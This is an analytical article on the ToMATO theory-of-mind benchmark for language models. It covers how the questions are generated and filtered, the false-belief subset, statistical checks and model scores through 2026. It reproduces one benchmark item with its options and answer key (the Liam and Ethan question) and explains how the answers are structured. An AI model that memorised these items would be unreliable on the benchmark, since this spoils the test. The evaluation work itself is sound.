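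This method avoids some of the clues that wrong answers often contain. The same model writes all four options while playing the same character under the same instructions, so the correct one should not stand out by its length or style. Its wording should not reveal it either, because each thought, before any filtering, is the correct answer to one question and a distractor in three others on average. It is therefore correct in about a quarter of its appearances, the same rate as guessing. Shinoda and colleagues found that 1.16% of the words in ToMATO's options were significantly more or less common in correct answers, compared with 4.49% in FANToM and 6.04% in ToMBench, another theory-of-mind benchmark.

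The distractors also make it harder to answer from a general impression of a character. If Liam is worried about Ethan throughout, several options may mention worry, and the tested model has to match each thought to its moment. However, more than one option may be true, because people can feel worried and determined at the same time, and a thought from one turn can still describe the next one well.

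### Liam and Ethan

Liam asks whether everything is okay. Ethan claims to be busy, but when Liam presses him, he admits that the restaurant has been slow and that he is behind on some bills. He insists that he will figure it out. Liam tells him he won't manage it on his own and offers to look at his finances. Ethan says he doesn't want to be a burden, but then agrees that "a fresh set of eyes would help".

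The question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels at this point. In shortened form, the options are:

- A: concerned and keen to help, but perhaps worried about getting involved
- B: determined and serious, taking charge so that Ethan gets back on track
- C: concerned but annoyed, as if he had seen this coming and wished Ethan had come to him sooner
- D: warm and friendly, happy to be able to help

The correct answer is C, because that is what the model playing Ethan wrote just before this line. The dialogue offers some support for it. Liam has had to ask twice, and he sounds impatient when he tells Ethan that he won't figure it out on his own. Ethan's worry about being a burden also makes sense if he thinks Liam is annoyed with him.

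But B is at least as easy to defend. Liam has just told Ethan that he needs a plan and offered to go through his finances, which is close to taking charge. Nothing Liam says suggests that he saw the problem coming. A reader who chose B would have understood the conversation well but would get no credit.

The wording adds to the difficulty because the program changes "I" to "he", so both men become "he". In option C, Liam is exasperated that "he didn't come to him sooner". Ethan's original thought presumably had "I didn't come to him sooner", which is much clearer. This problem is less common when the characters are a man and a woman, because "he" and "she" distinguish them.

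### Filtering the questions

Shinoda and colleagues started with 11,200 candidate questions, 14 from each of 800 conversations. Three annotators first read each conversation to check that it was consistent and harmless. A majority of them rejected 47, which left 753 conversations.

The annotators also judged whether the answer marked as correct was the only correct option. A majority accepted 91.7% of the 11,200 questions, and the 8.3% rejection rate is close to that of the similar check on FANToM. But ToMATO also required GPT-4o mini to accept each question, and only 5,401, less than half, passed both tests.

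The additional check therefore removed far more questions than the human check. The annotators accepted about 10,270 questions, but about 4,870 of these are missing from the final benchmark. The 47 rejected conversations can account for at most 658 of the missing questions. GPT-4o mini must have rejected the rest, which is at least 4,200 questions, or at least 44% of those that would otherwise have been included.

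The proportion that survived varies by mental state. If each type began with 160 conversations, as in the code, each combination of mental state and order had 1,120 candidates.

| Mental state | First-order questions kept | Second-order questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 551 (49%) | 558 (50%) |
| Intention | 595 (53%) | 515 (46%) |
| Desire | 453 (40%) | 572 (51%) |
| Emotion | 495 (44%) | 501 (45%) |
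| Knowledge | 582 (52%) | 579 (52%) |

First-order desires lost the most. A likely reason is that each character has one goal for the whole conversation. The man who wants the chair for $80 wants the same thing in his second turn and his fifth, so several of his recorded thoughts may correctly answer the same question.

#### What the GPT-4o mini check could do to the benchmark

There are good reasons for a strict check. Many questions probably had two defensible answers, as the one about Ethan arguably does, and annotators who can see which answer is marked correct may accept it too readily. If GPT-4o mini mostly removed ambiguous questions, the check improved the benchmark.

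But GPT-4o mini is also one of the models that Shinoda and colleagues tested. If it tended to reject questions whose answers it judged unlikely, the remaining questions would be easier than the original set for GPT-4o mini, and perhaps for other models that make similar judgments. GPT-4o mini's own score would then be too high. The filtering cannot have removed every question it would get wrong, since it later answered about a quarter of the remaining ones incorrectly.

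The number of rejected questions does not show whether GPT-4o mini mostly removed faulty questions or good ones that it found hard. People could be asked to answer a sample of the rejected questions without seeing which answer was marked correct. If they usually chose the recorded thought, the check removed good questions. Many of these would probably involve a character whose words give a misleading impression of what he or she is thinking, which is also how the other character comes to hold a false belief.

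## How hidden thoughts and goals lead to false beliefs in ToMATO

To explain what they count as a false belief, Shinoda and colleagues give the example of Alice, who feels frustrated, and Bob, who thinks she feels relieved. Bob is wrong because he hears only Alice's words and does not know her thoughts, goal or personality. Both are present for the whole conversation, whereas in FANToM a character misses something because she is out of the room. Questions about mistakes like Bob's form ToMATO-FB, a subset of the benchmark.

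### Comparing two recorded thoughts

Each turn of a ToMATO conversation produces two thoughts about the same person. Just before speaking, Alice writes that she feels frustrated ($m_i^{A,T_1}$). After hearing her line, Bob writes that he thinks she feels relieved ($m_i^{B,T_2}$). Three human annotators and GPT-4o mini compared the two thoughts and judged whether Bob had understood Alice. The question about Bob's thought went into ToMATO-FB only if GPT-4o mini and a majority of the annotators agreed that he had at least partly misunderstood her.

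In a later paper, *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026), the same group wrote the rule in symbols. If Bob thinks that Alice feels $Y$ while she actually feels $X$, his belief is true when $X = Y$ and false when $X \neq Y$. This works well for "frustrated" and "relieved", but most thoughts in ToMATO are long sentences that mention more than one feeling, and two of them will almost never match exactly. The judges have to decide how big a difference matters, and even a small one can count as "partly misunderstood".

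Two thoughts can also differ without either being wrong, because a recorded thought is only one sentence out of everything a character might believe, want or feel at that moment. Suppose Ana thinks "I know that the van broke down last month" while Ben thinks "I think that she knows the van is blue". If Ana knows both things, Ben is right even though his sentence doesn't match hers.

Liam and Ethan's conversation shows how this could affect a judgment. Ethan thought Liam was concerned but annoyed, and exasperated that Ethan hadn't come to him sooner. In the full transcript, which Shinoda and colleagues printed in the later paper, Liam next tells Ethan not to be so stubborn and to come to him sooner next time, so Ethan seems to have read him well. But if Liam's recorded thought at that turn had mentioned only his determination to help, a strict judge could have marked Ethan's belief as partly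 false.

### The 806 questions in ToMATO-FB

ToMATO-FB contains 806 of the benchmark's 2,725 second-order questions, or 29.6%.

| What the false belief is about | Questions in ToMATO-FB | Share of second-order questions of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Another's belief | 237 | 42.5% |
| Another's intention | 122 | 23.7% |
| Another's desire | 158 | 27.6% |
| Another's emotion | 127 | 25.3% |
| Another's knowledge | 162 | 28.0% |

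Mistakes about beliefs are far more common than mistakes about other mental states, and the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Part of the reason may be that a thought beginning "I think" can be about almost anything, so two characters' sentences can easily end up on different subjects. This can't be the full explanation, because the same is true of "I know", and mistakes about knowledge are no more common than mistakes about desires.

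The annotators alone found many more false beliefs. A majority of them saw one in 49.8% of 4,438 second-order questions, many of which ToMATO must have later dropped. GPT-4o mini found false beliefs at a similar rate, 46.6%, in a separate test of 3,000 cases. If the annotators and GPT-4o mini had judged independently at these rates, they would have agreed on a false belief in about 23% of questions by chance, and the most they could have agreed on is about 47%. The actual figure of 29.6% is closer to chance, which suggests that they often disagreed about which beliefs were false. The comparison is rough because the later filtering may have removed more false beliefs than true ones.

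Requiring the annotators and GPT-4o mini to agree makes ToMATO-FB more reliable, but it leaves the disputed cases among the other questions. In the later paper, Shinoda and colleagues report separate scores for "true belief" and "false belief" questions. The two sets of scores average out to the scores for all second-order questions, so the "true belief" group must be the other 1,919. At the rates above, the annotators or GPT-4o mini would have labelled around half of these as false beliefs. Comparing the two groups therefore means comparing clear false beliefs with a mixture of true and disputed ones.

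### Does hiding information cause the mistakes?

Shinoda and colleagues expected characters to misunderstand each other more often when they couldn't see each other's thoughts, goals and personalities. They tested this with an ablation that varied whether each character could read the other's thoughts and whether it could see the other's system prompt, which contains the goal and personality. In their released code, a single setting reveals the thoughts by leaving the bracketed thought in the message that the other model receives. For each of the four combinations of visible or hidden thoughts and system prompts, GPT-4o mini judged 3,000 pairs of thoughts and three annotators judged 200 by majority vote.

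| Hidden from the other character | False beliefs according to GPT-4o mini | False beliefs according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and system prompts | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Thoughts only | 40.4% | 32.0% |
| System prompts only | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| Nothing | 39.0% | 30.5% |

Shinoda and colleagues concluded that hiding both thoughts and goals encourages false beliefs. In a Japanese version of the paper, they put the increase at about 20 percentage points based on human judgments, and 7.6 points based on GPT-4o mini's.

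#### Sampling error

With only 200 human judgments per condition, some of the differences could be due to chance. For two percentages $p_1$ and $p_2$, based on $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

For the human judgments with everything hidden and nothing hidden, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{200} + \frac{0.305 \times 0.695}{200}} \approx 0.048$$

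or 4.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 9.4 points, so the increase of 20.5 points is probably somewhere between 11 and 30. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives these results, in percentage points:

| Change | Effect according to GPT-4o mini | Effect according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Hide thoughts while system prompts are visible | +1.4 ± 2.5 | +1.5 ± 9.1 |
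| Hide thoughts when system prompts are already hidden | +0.6 ± 2.5 | +19.0 ± 9.5 |
| Hide system prompts while thoughts are visible | +7.0 ± 2.5 | +1.5 ± 9.1 |
| Hide system prompts when thoughts are already hidden | +6.2 ± 2.5 | +19.0 ± 9.5 |
| Hide both | +7.6 ± 2.5 | +20.5 ± 9.4 |

The true margins may be wider, because the formula treats every case as independent. Each conversation supplies up to seven pairs of thoughts, and a character who misreads the other in one turn may well do so again in the next. Even if the margins doubled, hiding both kinds of information would still have a clear effect according to both GPT-4o mini and the human annotators. The annotators' larger set of judgments also supports the 51.0% in the ablation, since it gave 49.8% on 4,438 questions with everything hidden as usual.

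#### Thoughts or system prompts

The conclusion is well supported if it means that hiding everything leads to more false beliefs than hiding nothing. It is less clear what each kind of hidden information contributes.

In the human judgments, hiding only one kind of information made almost no difference. The annotators found 61 false beliefs out of 200 with nothing hidden, 64 with only thoughts hidden, 64 with only system prompts hidden, and 102 with both hidden. This makes sense if either kind of information is enough to understand the other character. For example, the man selling his chair for $100 privately hopes to get $90. A buyer can guess his thoughts from his goal, or soon learn his goal from his thoughts, and has to rely on what he says only when both are hidden.

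GPT-4o mini's judgments do not fit that explanation. In its judgments, hiding system prompts raised the rate of false beliefs by six or seven points, whether or not the characters could read each other's thoughts. Hiding thoughts raised it by about one point, which is within the margin of error. On this evidence, hiding thoughts, ToMATO's most distinctive feature, contributes little or nothing to false beliefs, and the hidden goals and personalities explain nearly all of the increase.

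The difference between the human and GPT-4o mini results is probably more than noise. In the human judgments, hiding both kinds of information added 17.5 points (±13.1) more than the two separate effects combined, compared with −0.8 points (±3.5) for GPT-4o mini. But the human result rests on four conditions with only 200 cases each, and it could not be clearly distinguished from noise if cases from the same conversation were strongly correlated. Having people judge about a thousand cases per condition would largely settle the question.

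The annotators' results are easier to believe than GPT-4o mini's in one respect, because Bob should misunderstand Alice's thought far less often when he can read it just before writing his own. With system prompts hidden, making thoughts visible lowered the rate of misunderstanding from 51.0% to 32.0% by the annotators' count, but only from 46.6% to 46.0% by GPT-4o mini's. Either the model playing Bob made little use of what it had read, or GPT-4o mini often counted something other than misunderstanding.

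### False beliefs with nothing hidden

Even when the characters could see everything, people found false beliefs in 30.5% of cases and GPT-4o mini found them in 39.0%. This is strange, because one character, Bob, has just read a sentence stating how the other, Alice, feels.

The low bar for a false belief probably explains part of it. If Alice feels "frustrated but hopeful" and Bob thinks she feels "frustrated and tired", he has partly misunderstood her, although most people would say he got the main point. GPT-4o mini may also be more likely than the annotators to call a belief false, at least when nothing is hidden. Adding pairs in which Bob's thought restates Alice's in other words could measure this, because a good judge should find almost no false beliefs in them.

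The way the program generates thoughts may add to the problem. Bob's model samples a new sentence instead of copying what Alice wrote, and that sentence may describe a different part of her mood. The system prompt also tells each character to have different thoughts in different turns. If Alice stays frustrated for four turns, Bob's model still has to write four different descriptions of how she feels, and some may depart from what he has read.

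Timing could also cause false beliefs, especially about intentions. Alice may write that she will ask for a discount and then ask for one in the same turn. By the time Bob writes his thought, she has already asked, so he may reasonably guess her next step instead. But intentions have the smallest share of false beliefs in ToMATO-FB, so timing is unlikely to be a major cause.

Whatever the causes, they probably also produce false beliefs when information is hidden. If so, hiding it accounts for only about 40% of the false beliefs that people found under the usual conditions (20.5 out of 51.0 points) and 16% of those that GPT-4o mini found (7.6 out of 46.6). The proportion may be higher in ToMATO-FB, where people and GPT-4o mini had to agree, but the ablation gives only a separate rate for each.

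This weakens the claim that ToMATO-FB tests whether a model understands mistakes that come from unequal information. The questions are still valid, because they are about what Bob thinks, and the correct answer is the thought that the model playing Bob wrote down, whether or not he was right about Alice.

### How ToMATO-FB differs from the Sally-Anne task

Sally's belief that the marble was in the basket was true until Anne moved it to the box, and nobody needs to judge whether Sally is only partly wrong. Bob's belief, by contrast, may never have been true, and often no single event explains why he is wrong.

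The reader's position is different too. A child who hears about Sally has to set aside their own knowledge of the marble, and psychologists call this difficulty the curse of knowledge. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues found in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* that young children were just as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task that did not require them to overcome the curse.

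In ToMATO-FB, the tested model reads only the spoken lines, so it never learns for certain that Alice is frustrated and has no known fact to set aside. The task is difficult because the model must work out from the dialogue how Bob thought Alice felt.

This arrangement does avoid a problem that *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) warns about, where a participant might pass a false-belief task without theory of mind by assuming that the character will make a mistake. In the Sally-Anne task, a child who knows that the marble is in the box and expects Sally to be wrong has only the basket left to choose. The same assumption does not help in ToMATO-FB, because the tested model does not know the truth and all four options are things that Bob thought at some point.

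#### The missing option

The box is a possible answer in the Sally-Anne task, and three-year-olds show their reality bias by choosing it. The equivalent in ToMATO-FB would be an option saying that Bob thinks Alice feels frustrated. The program does not add one, because it takes all three distractors from Bob's thoughts at other turns.

For example, two published questions ask how Ethan thinks Liam feels, one when Ethan claims that everything is fine and the other when he accepts help. The options in both are Ethan's thoughts about Liam, rather than Liam's own account of his feelings. One option, that Liam is concerned but perhaps worried about getting involved, appears in both.

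The true state can still appear as a distractor by coincidence. For example, Bob may have thought two turns earlier that Alice was frustrated, and the program may have picked that thought as a distractor. ToMATO does not mark the questions where this happens, so an ordinary score can't show how often a model chose the truth over Bob's belief.

Suppose the correct answer is "relieved" and the distractors are "nervous", "grateful" and "hopeful". A model that picks "nervous" may have noticed Alice's frustration, assumed that Bob noticed it too, and chosen the closest option. It may instead have matched one of Bob's other thoughts to the wrong turn, or misread his reply. Each of these mistakes would produce the same wrong answer. In the modified story about Murat's chocolate, each level of reasoning led to a different location, so the researchers could tell from the answers how most of the children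 had reasoned.

Models score lower on ToMATO-FB than on the other second-order questions. They might be answering with Alice's real feelings instead of what Bob thinks she feels, but the gap would also appear if Bob's mistaken thoughts were harder to infer from what he says than accurate ones.

A small change to the questions could distinguish between these explanations. The tested model would read the dialogue and Alice's thoughts, but not Bob's, and one distractor would say that Bob thinks Alice feels frustrated. The existing conversations include Alice's thought at every turn. Random mistakes would fall on that distractor about a third of the time. A much larger share would mean that the model was making the same mistake as the three-year-olds who say that Sally will look in the box.

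## What models have scored on ToMATO and what the scores measure

Shinoda and colleagues tested nine language models on ToMATO, which they published in early 2025. Each model replied with the letter of the most probable option. Llama-3.1-70B, which is closely related to the model that wrote the conversations, did best with 77.9%. GPT-4o mini scored 73.5%, and the weakest model, Llama-3-8B, scored 47.5%. People scored 87.3%, and guessing would give 25%. All nine models are from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are now outdated, but the paper also reports human scores for every type of question.

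### Scores by mental state and order

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o mini and for people. The false-belief questions, which make up ToMATO-FB, are a subset of the second-order questions.

| | First-order: GPT-4o mini | First-order: people | Second-order: GPT-4o mini | Second-order: people | False belief: GPT-4o mini | False belief: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
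| Belief | 76.3 | 87.5 | 65.2 | 87.5 | 60.2 | 84.4 |
| Intention | 80.1 | 96.9 | 64.9 | 93.8 | 47.4 | 78.1 |
| Desire | 81.9 | 93.8 | 75.7 | 84.4 | 71.8 | 78.1 |
| Emotion | 77.2 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 81.2 | 72.0 | 71.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 96.9 | 69.6 | 87.5 | 58.6 | 93.8 |
| Average | 77.8 | 93.8 | 69.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 | 81.3 |

GPT-4o mini did worse on second-order questions than on first-order ones, and worse still on false beliefs. Llama-3.1-70B's scores also fell, from 82.7% on first-order questions to 73.4% on second-order questions and 65.0% on false beliefs. Shinoda and colleagues wrote that models lag behind people especially on false beliefs, but people's scores fall too. The gap between GPT-4o mini and people is 16 points on first-order questions, 17 on second-order questions and 19 on false beliefs. With so few human answers, the three-point increase in the gap could easily be chance.

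Most models scored higher on desires than on any other mental state. Shinoda and colleagues point out that children also understand desires before beliefs. The filtering may also have contributed, because it removed more first-order desire questions than any other type and may have left the clearest ones.

Knowledge was the hardest mental state in first-order questions, although people got 31 of those 32 questions right. In second-order questions, GPT-4o mini had more trouble with beliefs and intentions than with knowledge. Its lowest score, 47.4%, was on false beliefs about intentions.

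#### How precise the human scores are

Annotators answered 32 questions for each human cell in the table, so one question is worth about three percentage points. When $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers out of $n$, the Wilson method gives this 95% confidence interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

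On false beliefs about emotions, GPT-4o mini scored 72.0% and people scored 71.9%. The human score comes from 32 answers, 23 of them correct, and its interval is 55% to 84%, so GPT-4o mini may be well below people on these questions or somewhat above them. For first-order knowledge, GPT-4o mini's 73.3% is clearly below the human interval of 84% to 99%. GPT-4o mini's score falls inside the human interval in six of the 15 cells, including all three for desires.

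The models' scores have sampling error too. Shinoda and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.9 points for GPT-4o mini on false beliefs about emotions, but this measures only the variation across five runs on the same 127 questions. The score could easily have differed by several points on another set of 127 questions.

The overall human score of 87.3% also needs a correction. It averages all 15 human cells, including the five for false beliefs, while the models' overall scores count each question once and give false beliefs no extra weight. Without the false-belief cells, people averaged 90.3%, with a margin of error of about three points. On this fairer comparison, GPT-4o mini trailed people by 17 points instead of 14, and Llama-3.1-70B by 12 instead of nine.

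### Personality, step-by-step prompts and fine-tuning

Shinoda and colleagues tested whether models understand some personalities better than others. The differences were small on first-order questions, where GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 79.3% for agreeable characters and 76.3% for disagreeable ones. The largest gap was on second-order questions, where it scored 63.0% for neurotic characters and 71.0% for emotionally stable ones.

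This gap could be due to low conscientiousness, since all of ToMATO's neurotic characters are also unconscientious, and GPT-4o mini did worse on unconscientious characters in general. The questions about neurotic characters may also be harder. A method that picks the option sharing the most words with the question scored 37.0% for stable characters and 32.7% for neurotic ones. This method doesn't take personality into account, so neurotic characters' lines probably contain fewer clues to their thoughts. Human scores for each personality would show whether people have the same difficulty.

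Asking models to think step by step helped weak models most. Llama-3-8B rose from 47.5% to 60.4%, and its score on false beliefs rose from 32.8% to 50.7%. GPT-3.5 gained about five points overall. Llama-3-70B hardly changed, from 76.0% to 76.5%, because a small loss on first-order questions offset a gain on second-order ones. In their later paper, Shinoda and colleagues tried a more specific method, in which the model must begin its answer with "Let's put ourselves in Liam's shoes", with the name changed to match the character in the question.

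#### Training on ToMATO-style questions

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, had a much larger effect. Shinoda and colleagues generated 7,000 new questions from 100 scenarios outside the benchmark and trained Llama-3-8B on them. They then tested it separately on ToMATO scenarios from the same four sources as the training data, on ToMATO scenarios from the other four sources, and on SocialIQa, a benchmark of common-sense questions about social situations.

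| Model | ToMATO, familiar sources | ToMATO, new sources | SocialIQa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3 | 44.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 74.6 | 67.9 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.9 | 71.1 | 78.6 |

The trained model nearly matched GPT-4o mini on ToMATO. It improved by 24 points on familiar sources and 23 on new ones, so it had not just memorised the kinds of scenario it trained on. But its SocialIQa score fell by 17 points, and a general improvement in understanding people should have raised that score or at least left it unchanged.

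The fine-tuned model may have learned how Llama-3-70B writes a character's thoughts, since Llama-3-70B wrote all the thoughts in both the training data and the benchmark. This skill also helps under the scoring method used. Shinoda and colleagues calculated how likely the fine-tuned model was to write each of the four options and took the likeliest as its answer, instead of showing it the options together, which made performance worse. The change of method could account for part of the gain on ToMATO and part of the loss on SocialIQa, so scoring the original Llama-3-8B in the same way would be a useful control.

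### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, which has made them much better at mathematics and programming. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested whether this also helps with theory of mind. They compared nine models on three benchmarks, including ToMATO. The models included DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model related to DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen3 models, which can each run with reasoning on or off.

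| Model | Reasoning | First-order | Second-order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 85.2 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| o3 | Yes | 85.6 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 84.1 | 74.4 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 81.5 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 79.9 | 70.4 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 78.8 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 77.3 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 76.1 | 65.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 73.7 | 56.6 | 64.8 |

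The first-order and second-order figures are averages over the five mental states. The non-reasoning model scored higher overall in every pairing, but the half-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is too small to mean much, and o3 scored five points higher on second-order emotions. The differences in the other pairings are larger and mostly come from second-order questions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B scored about two points lower on first-order questions and nine points lower on second-order ones.

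The Qwen3 results are the best evidence of how reasoning affects scores, because the same model answers with and without it. GPT-4o and o3 also differ in other ways.

#### The option-matching explanation

Gong and colleagues suggest that reasoning models start from the options and look for something in the story that could justify each one, instead of first working out the answer. They call this option matching. It can lead a model to choose a wrong option because it found a way to justify it.

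Their main evidence comes from Hi-ToM, a benchmark of stories about people moving objects between containers. Its questions go up to the fourth order and have 15 options. When the researchers removed the options and asked for the location directly, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. They chose Hi-ToM because a program can easily check an answer such as "blue bottle".

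They did not remove the options from ToMATO in the same way, but they tried a related method on all three benchmarks. The model reasoned to an answer without seeing the options, then chose the option closest to it. This helped on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, because the model's own answer often matched none of the options. In one ToMBench question, for example, Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. The model took the smile to mean that they should go to the park, which is plausible but was not one of the options.

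Option matching is therefore a doubtful explanation for the ToMATO results. If the question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels, "worried about me" is a good answer, but it does not show which of Ethan's four recorded thoughts belongs to this line, so the task requires comparing the options.

#### The limit on output length

Gong and colleagues also found that wrong answers tended to be long. On Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1's errors peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest reduced its Hi-ToM score from 83.8% to 69.3%. They concluded that too much thinking harms performance, perhaps because a model keeps reconsidering until it abandons a correct first impression.

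The output limit may be a simpler explanation for the errors. The researchers set a maximum of 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. English text has roughly four to five characters per token, so a response would reach that limit at about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is where the errors peak. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no answer and gets no credit. Removing 15 options could help because the model would have less to write about and be less likely to run out of tokens.

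The 2,048-token limit may have covered only the final answer, because Gong and colleagues elsewhere describe the original runs as having no limit on thinking. Counting the unfinished responses would settle this.

On ToMATO, most of the disadvantage of reasoning disappeared when the researchers cut the models' reasoning short and made them answer. They interrupted Qwen3-8B when it was about to write "wait" for the third time, a sign that it was reconsidering. Its score rose from 64.8% to 70.0%, almost the same as its 70.5% without reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% with a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens and 73.2% without reasoning. These results don't show whether the disadvantage came from overthinking or from unfinished answers, since cutting reasoning short prevents both. But they suggest that reasoning itself made little difference on ToMATO. Changing o3's reasoning effort also had almost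 no effect on its score.

#### Tests where reasoning helped

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reached a more favourable conclusion after giving several models a different set of psychological tests and grading their explanations as well as their answers. Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without it on questions about a long story. On 14 altered versions of simple theory-of-mind tasks, it scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and seven without.

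In one of these tasks, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and writes a label on it. He then reads the label, "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself. The researchers argue that the model could already solve the problem, and that reasoning helps it do so more reliably.

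Other results in the same study count against a general gain in robustness. On a reworded version of ToMi, the reasoning model o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions. GPT-4o scored 38.5% on the false-belief questions and 80.5% on the true-belief ones. o1-preview had the higher average, 68.0% against 59.5%, but it seems to have answered as if characters held false beliefs even when they didn't.

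These findings do not contradict the ToMATO results. Jake's story contains a fact that settles the answer, and a model that checks its work can find it. When Ethan accepts Liam's help, the conversation may contain no further evidence about whether he thinks Liam is annoyed or determined. More reasoning can produce arguments for both answers without making either more certain.

One training experiment also found that learning to reason helped less with conversations than with stories. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small Qwen model on only the correct answers to theory-of-mind questions. They trained another to reason before answering and rewarded it when its final answer was right. The second version scored 6.0 points higher than the first on OpenToM, which consists of narrated stories, but only 2.1 points higher on ToMATO.

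### Scores from October 2026

The newest ToMATO scores come from *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which tests Jev, a "typed decision model" from the company TypeSafe AI. Such a model receives a situation, a question and a list of options, then returns one option and a probability for every option, rather than free text. Chung and colleagues think Jev could be a component of assistants that repeatedly have to judge what someone wants or believes, because it is fast and cheap.

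They used 1,396 ToMATO questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, and combined first-order and second-order questions.

| Model | Belief | Desire and intention | Emotion | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13 | 82.7 | 86.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 80.3 | 84.2 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2 | 84.8 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.1 | 77.8 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 75.1 |
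| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 59.3 | 66.8 |

Jev's lead of 1.7 points over GPT-5.6-Luna is small for a sample of this size. The questions also come from only 40 groups of related items, so they are less varied than the same number of unrelated questions would be. The scores of GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash don't show what the best models of 2026 can do, because GPT-5.6-Luna is an inexpensive model that Chung and colleagues ran at low reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran with its reasoning off.

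Jev was much more accurate when it assigned a high probability to its answer. It gave its chosen option a probability of at least 90% on 651 questions, and 12 of those answers (1.8%) were wrong. On the other 745 questions, about 29% of its answers were wrong. So nearly half of the questions were easy for Jev. The rest may be difficult, or may have more than one good answer.

#### The unexplained GPT-3.5 score

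GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 81.6% in Chung and colleagues' tests but 55.8% in the original tests. Sampling cannot explain this 26-point difference, because GPT-4o mini's score changed by less than two points, from 73.5% to 75.1%. If GPT-3.5 Turbo is the 2023 version that Chung and colleagues name, it cannot have seen ToMATO in training either, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

GPT-3.5's other results are surprisingly good too. Across the study's nine benchmarks, it did slightly better than GPT-5.6-Luna, which is almost three years newer. Chung and colleagues do not explain its ToMATO score. They accessed the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, so a different model may have answered, though this is speculation. Until somebody reproduces the score, it is not good evidence about GPT-3.5.

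#### Missing scores for the strongest models

GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4, the leading model families of late 2026, seem to have no published ToMATO scores. The best published result on the whole benchmark is apparently still 82.2%, by GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models scored much higher than earlier ones on FANToM, so GPT-4o's result does not show that current models still score below people on ToMATO.

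### Can a model score well without understanding the characters?

The word-overlap method scored 36.8% overall, almost 12 points above chance, which gives a first indication of how much shallow clues help. This is not necessarily a flaw, because the question quotes the character's line, which shares some vocabulary with the thought behind it, and a person would use this clue too. Still, a few of the weaker models did worse than word overlap on false beliefs. On false beliefs about knowledge, the method scored 46.3%, compared with 27.8% for Llama-3-8B.

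The low share of biased words in ToMATO's options, 1.16% against 4.49% in FANToM, is less informative than it seems. Shinoda and colleagues counted a word as biased if its link with correct options crossed a threshold of $|z| \geq 1.96$, which about 5% of common words would do even if none of them gave anything away. Rare words have almost no chance of crossing it. If a word appears only once, in a correct option, and a quarter of options are correct, then

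$$z = \frac{1 - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 1.73$$

which is below the threshold. A benchmark with many rare words can therefore get a low percentage for that reason alone. The result for ToMATO is still reassuring, because reusing the same thoughts as answers and distractors keeps most words balanced.

#### An audit of eight benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues searched for more complicated shortcuts. They showed a language model some questions from a benchmark and asked it to propose simple rules for answering them, such as always choosing the last place where a character saw the object. They tried each rule on other questions and counted it as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 percentage points higher than chance or than always giving the most common answer. They also measured how strongly features of an option, such as its length, were associated with its being correct.

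ToMATO passed both checks, as did three other benchmarks. FANToM, ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM failed. A model could get the right answer on Hi-ToM 95% of the time by naming the place where the object was when the first person mentioned in the question left the room. It can apply this rule to "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?" without considering Emma or Jack.

Zhong and colleagues found that questions about where things are or who was present tend to have such rules, while questions about intentions usually do not. Passing the audit does not prove that ToMATO has no shortcuts, since the search covers only rules that a language model proposes. The 20-point threshold is also generous enough to exclude word overlap, which beats chance by 12 points on ToMATO.

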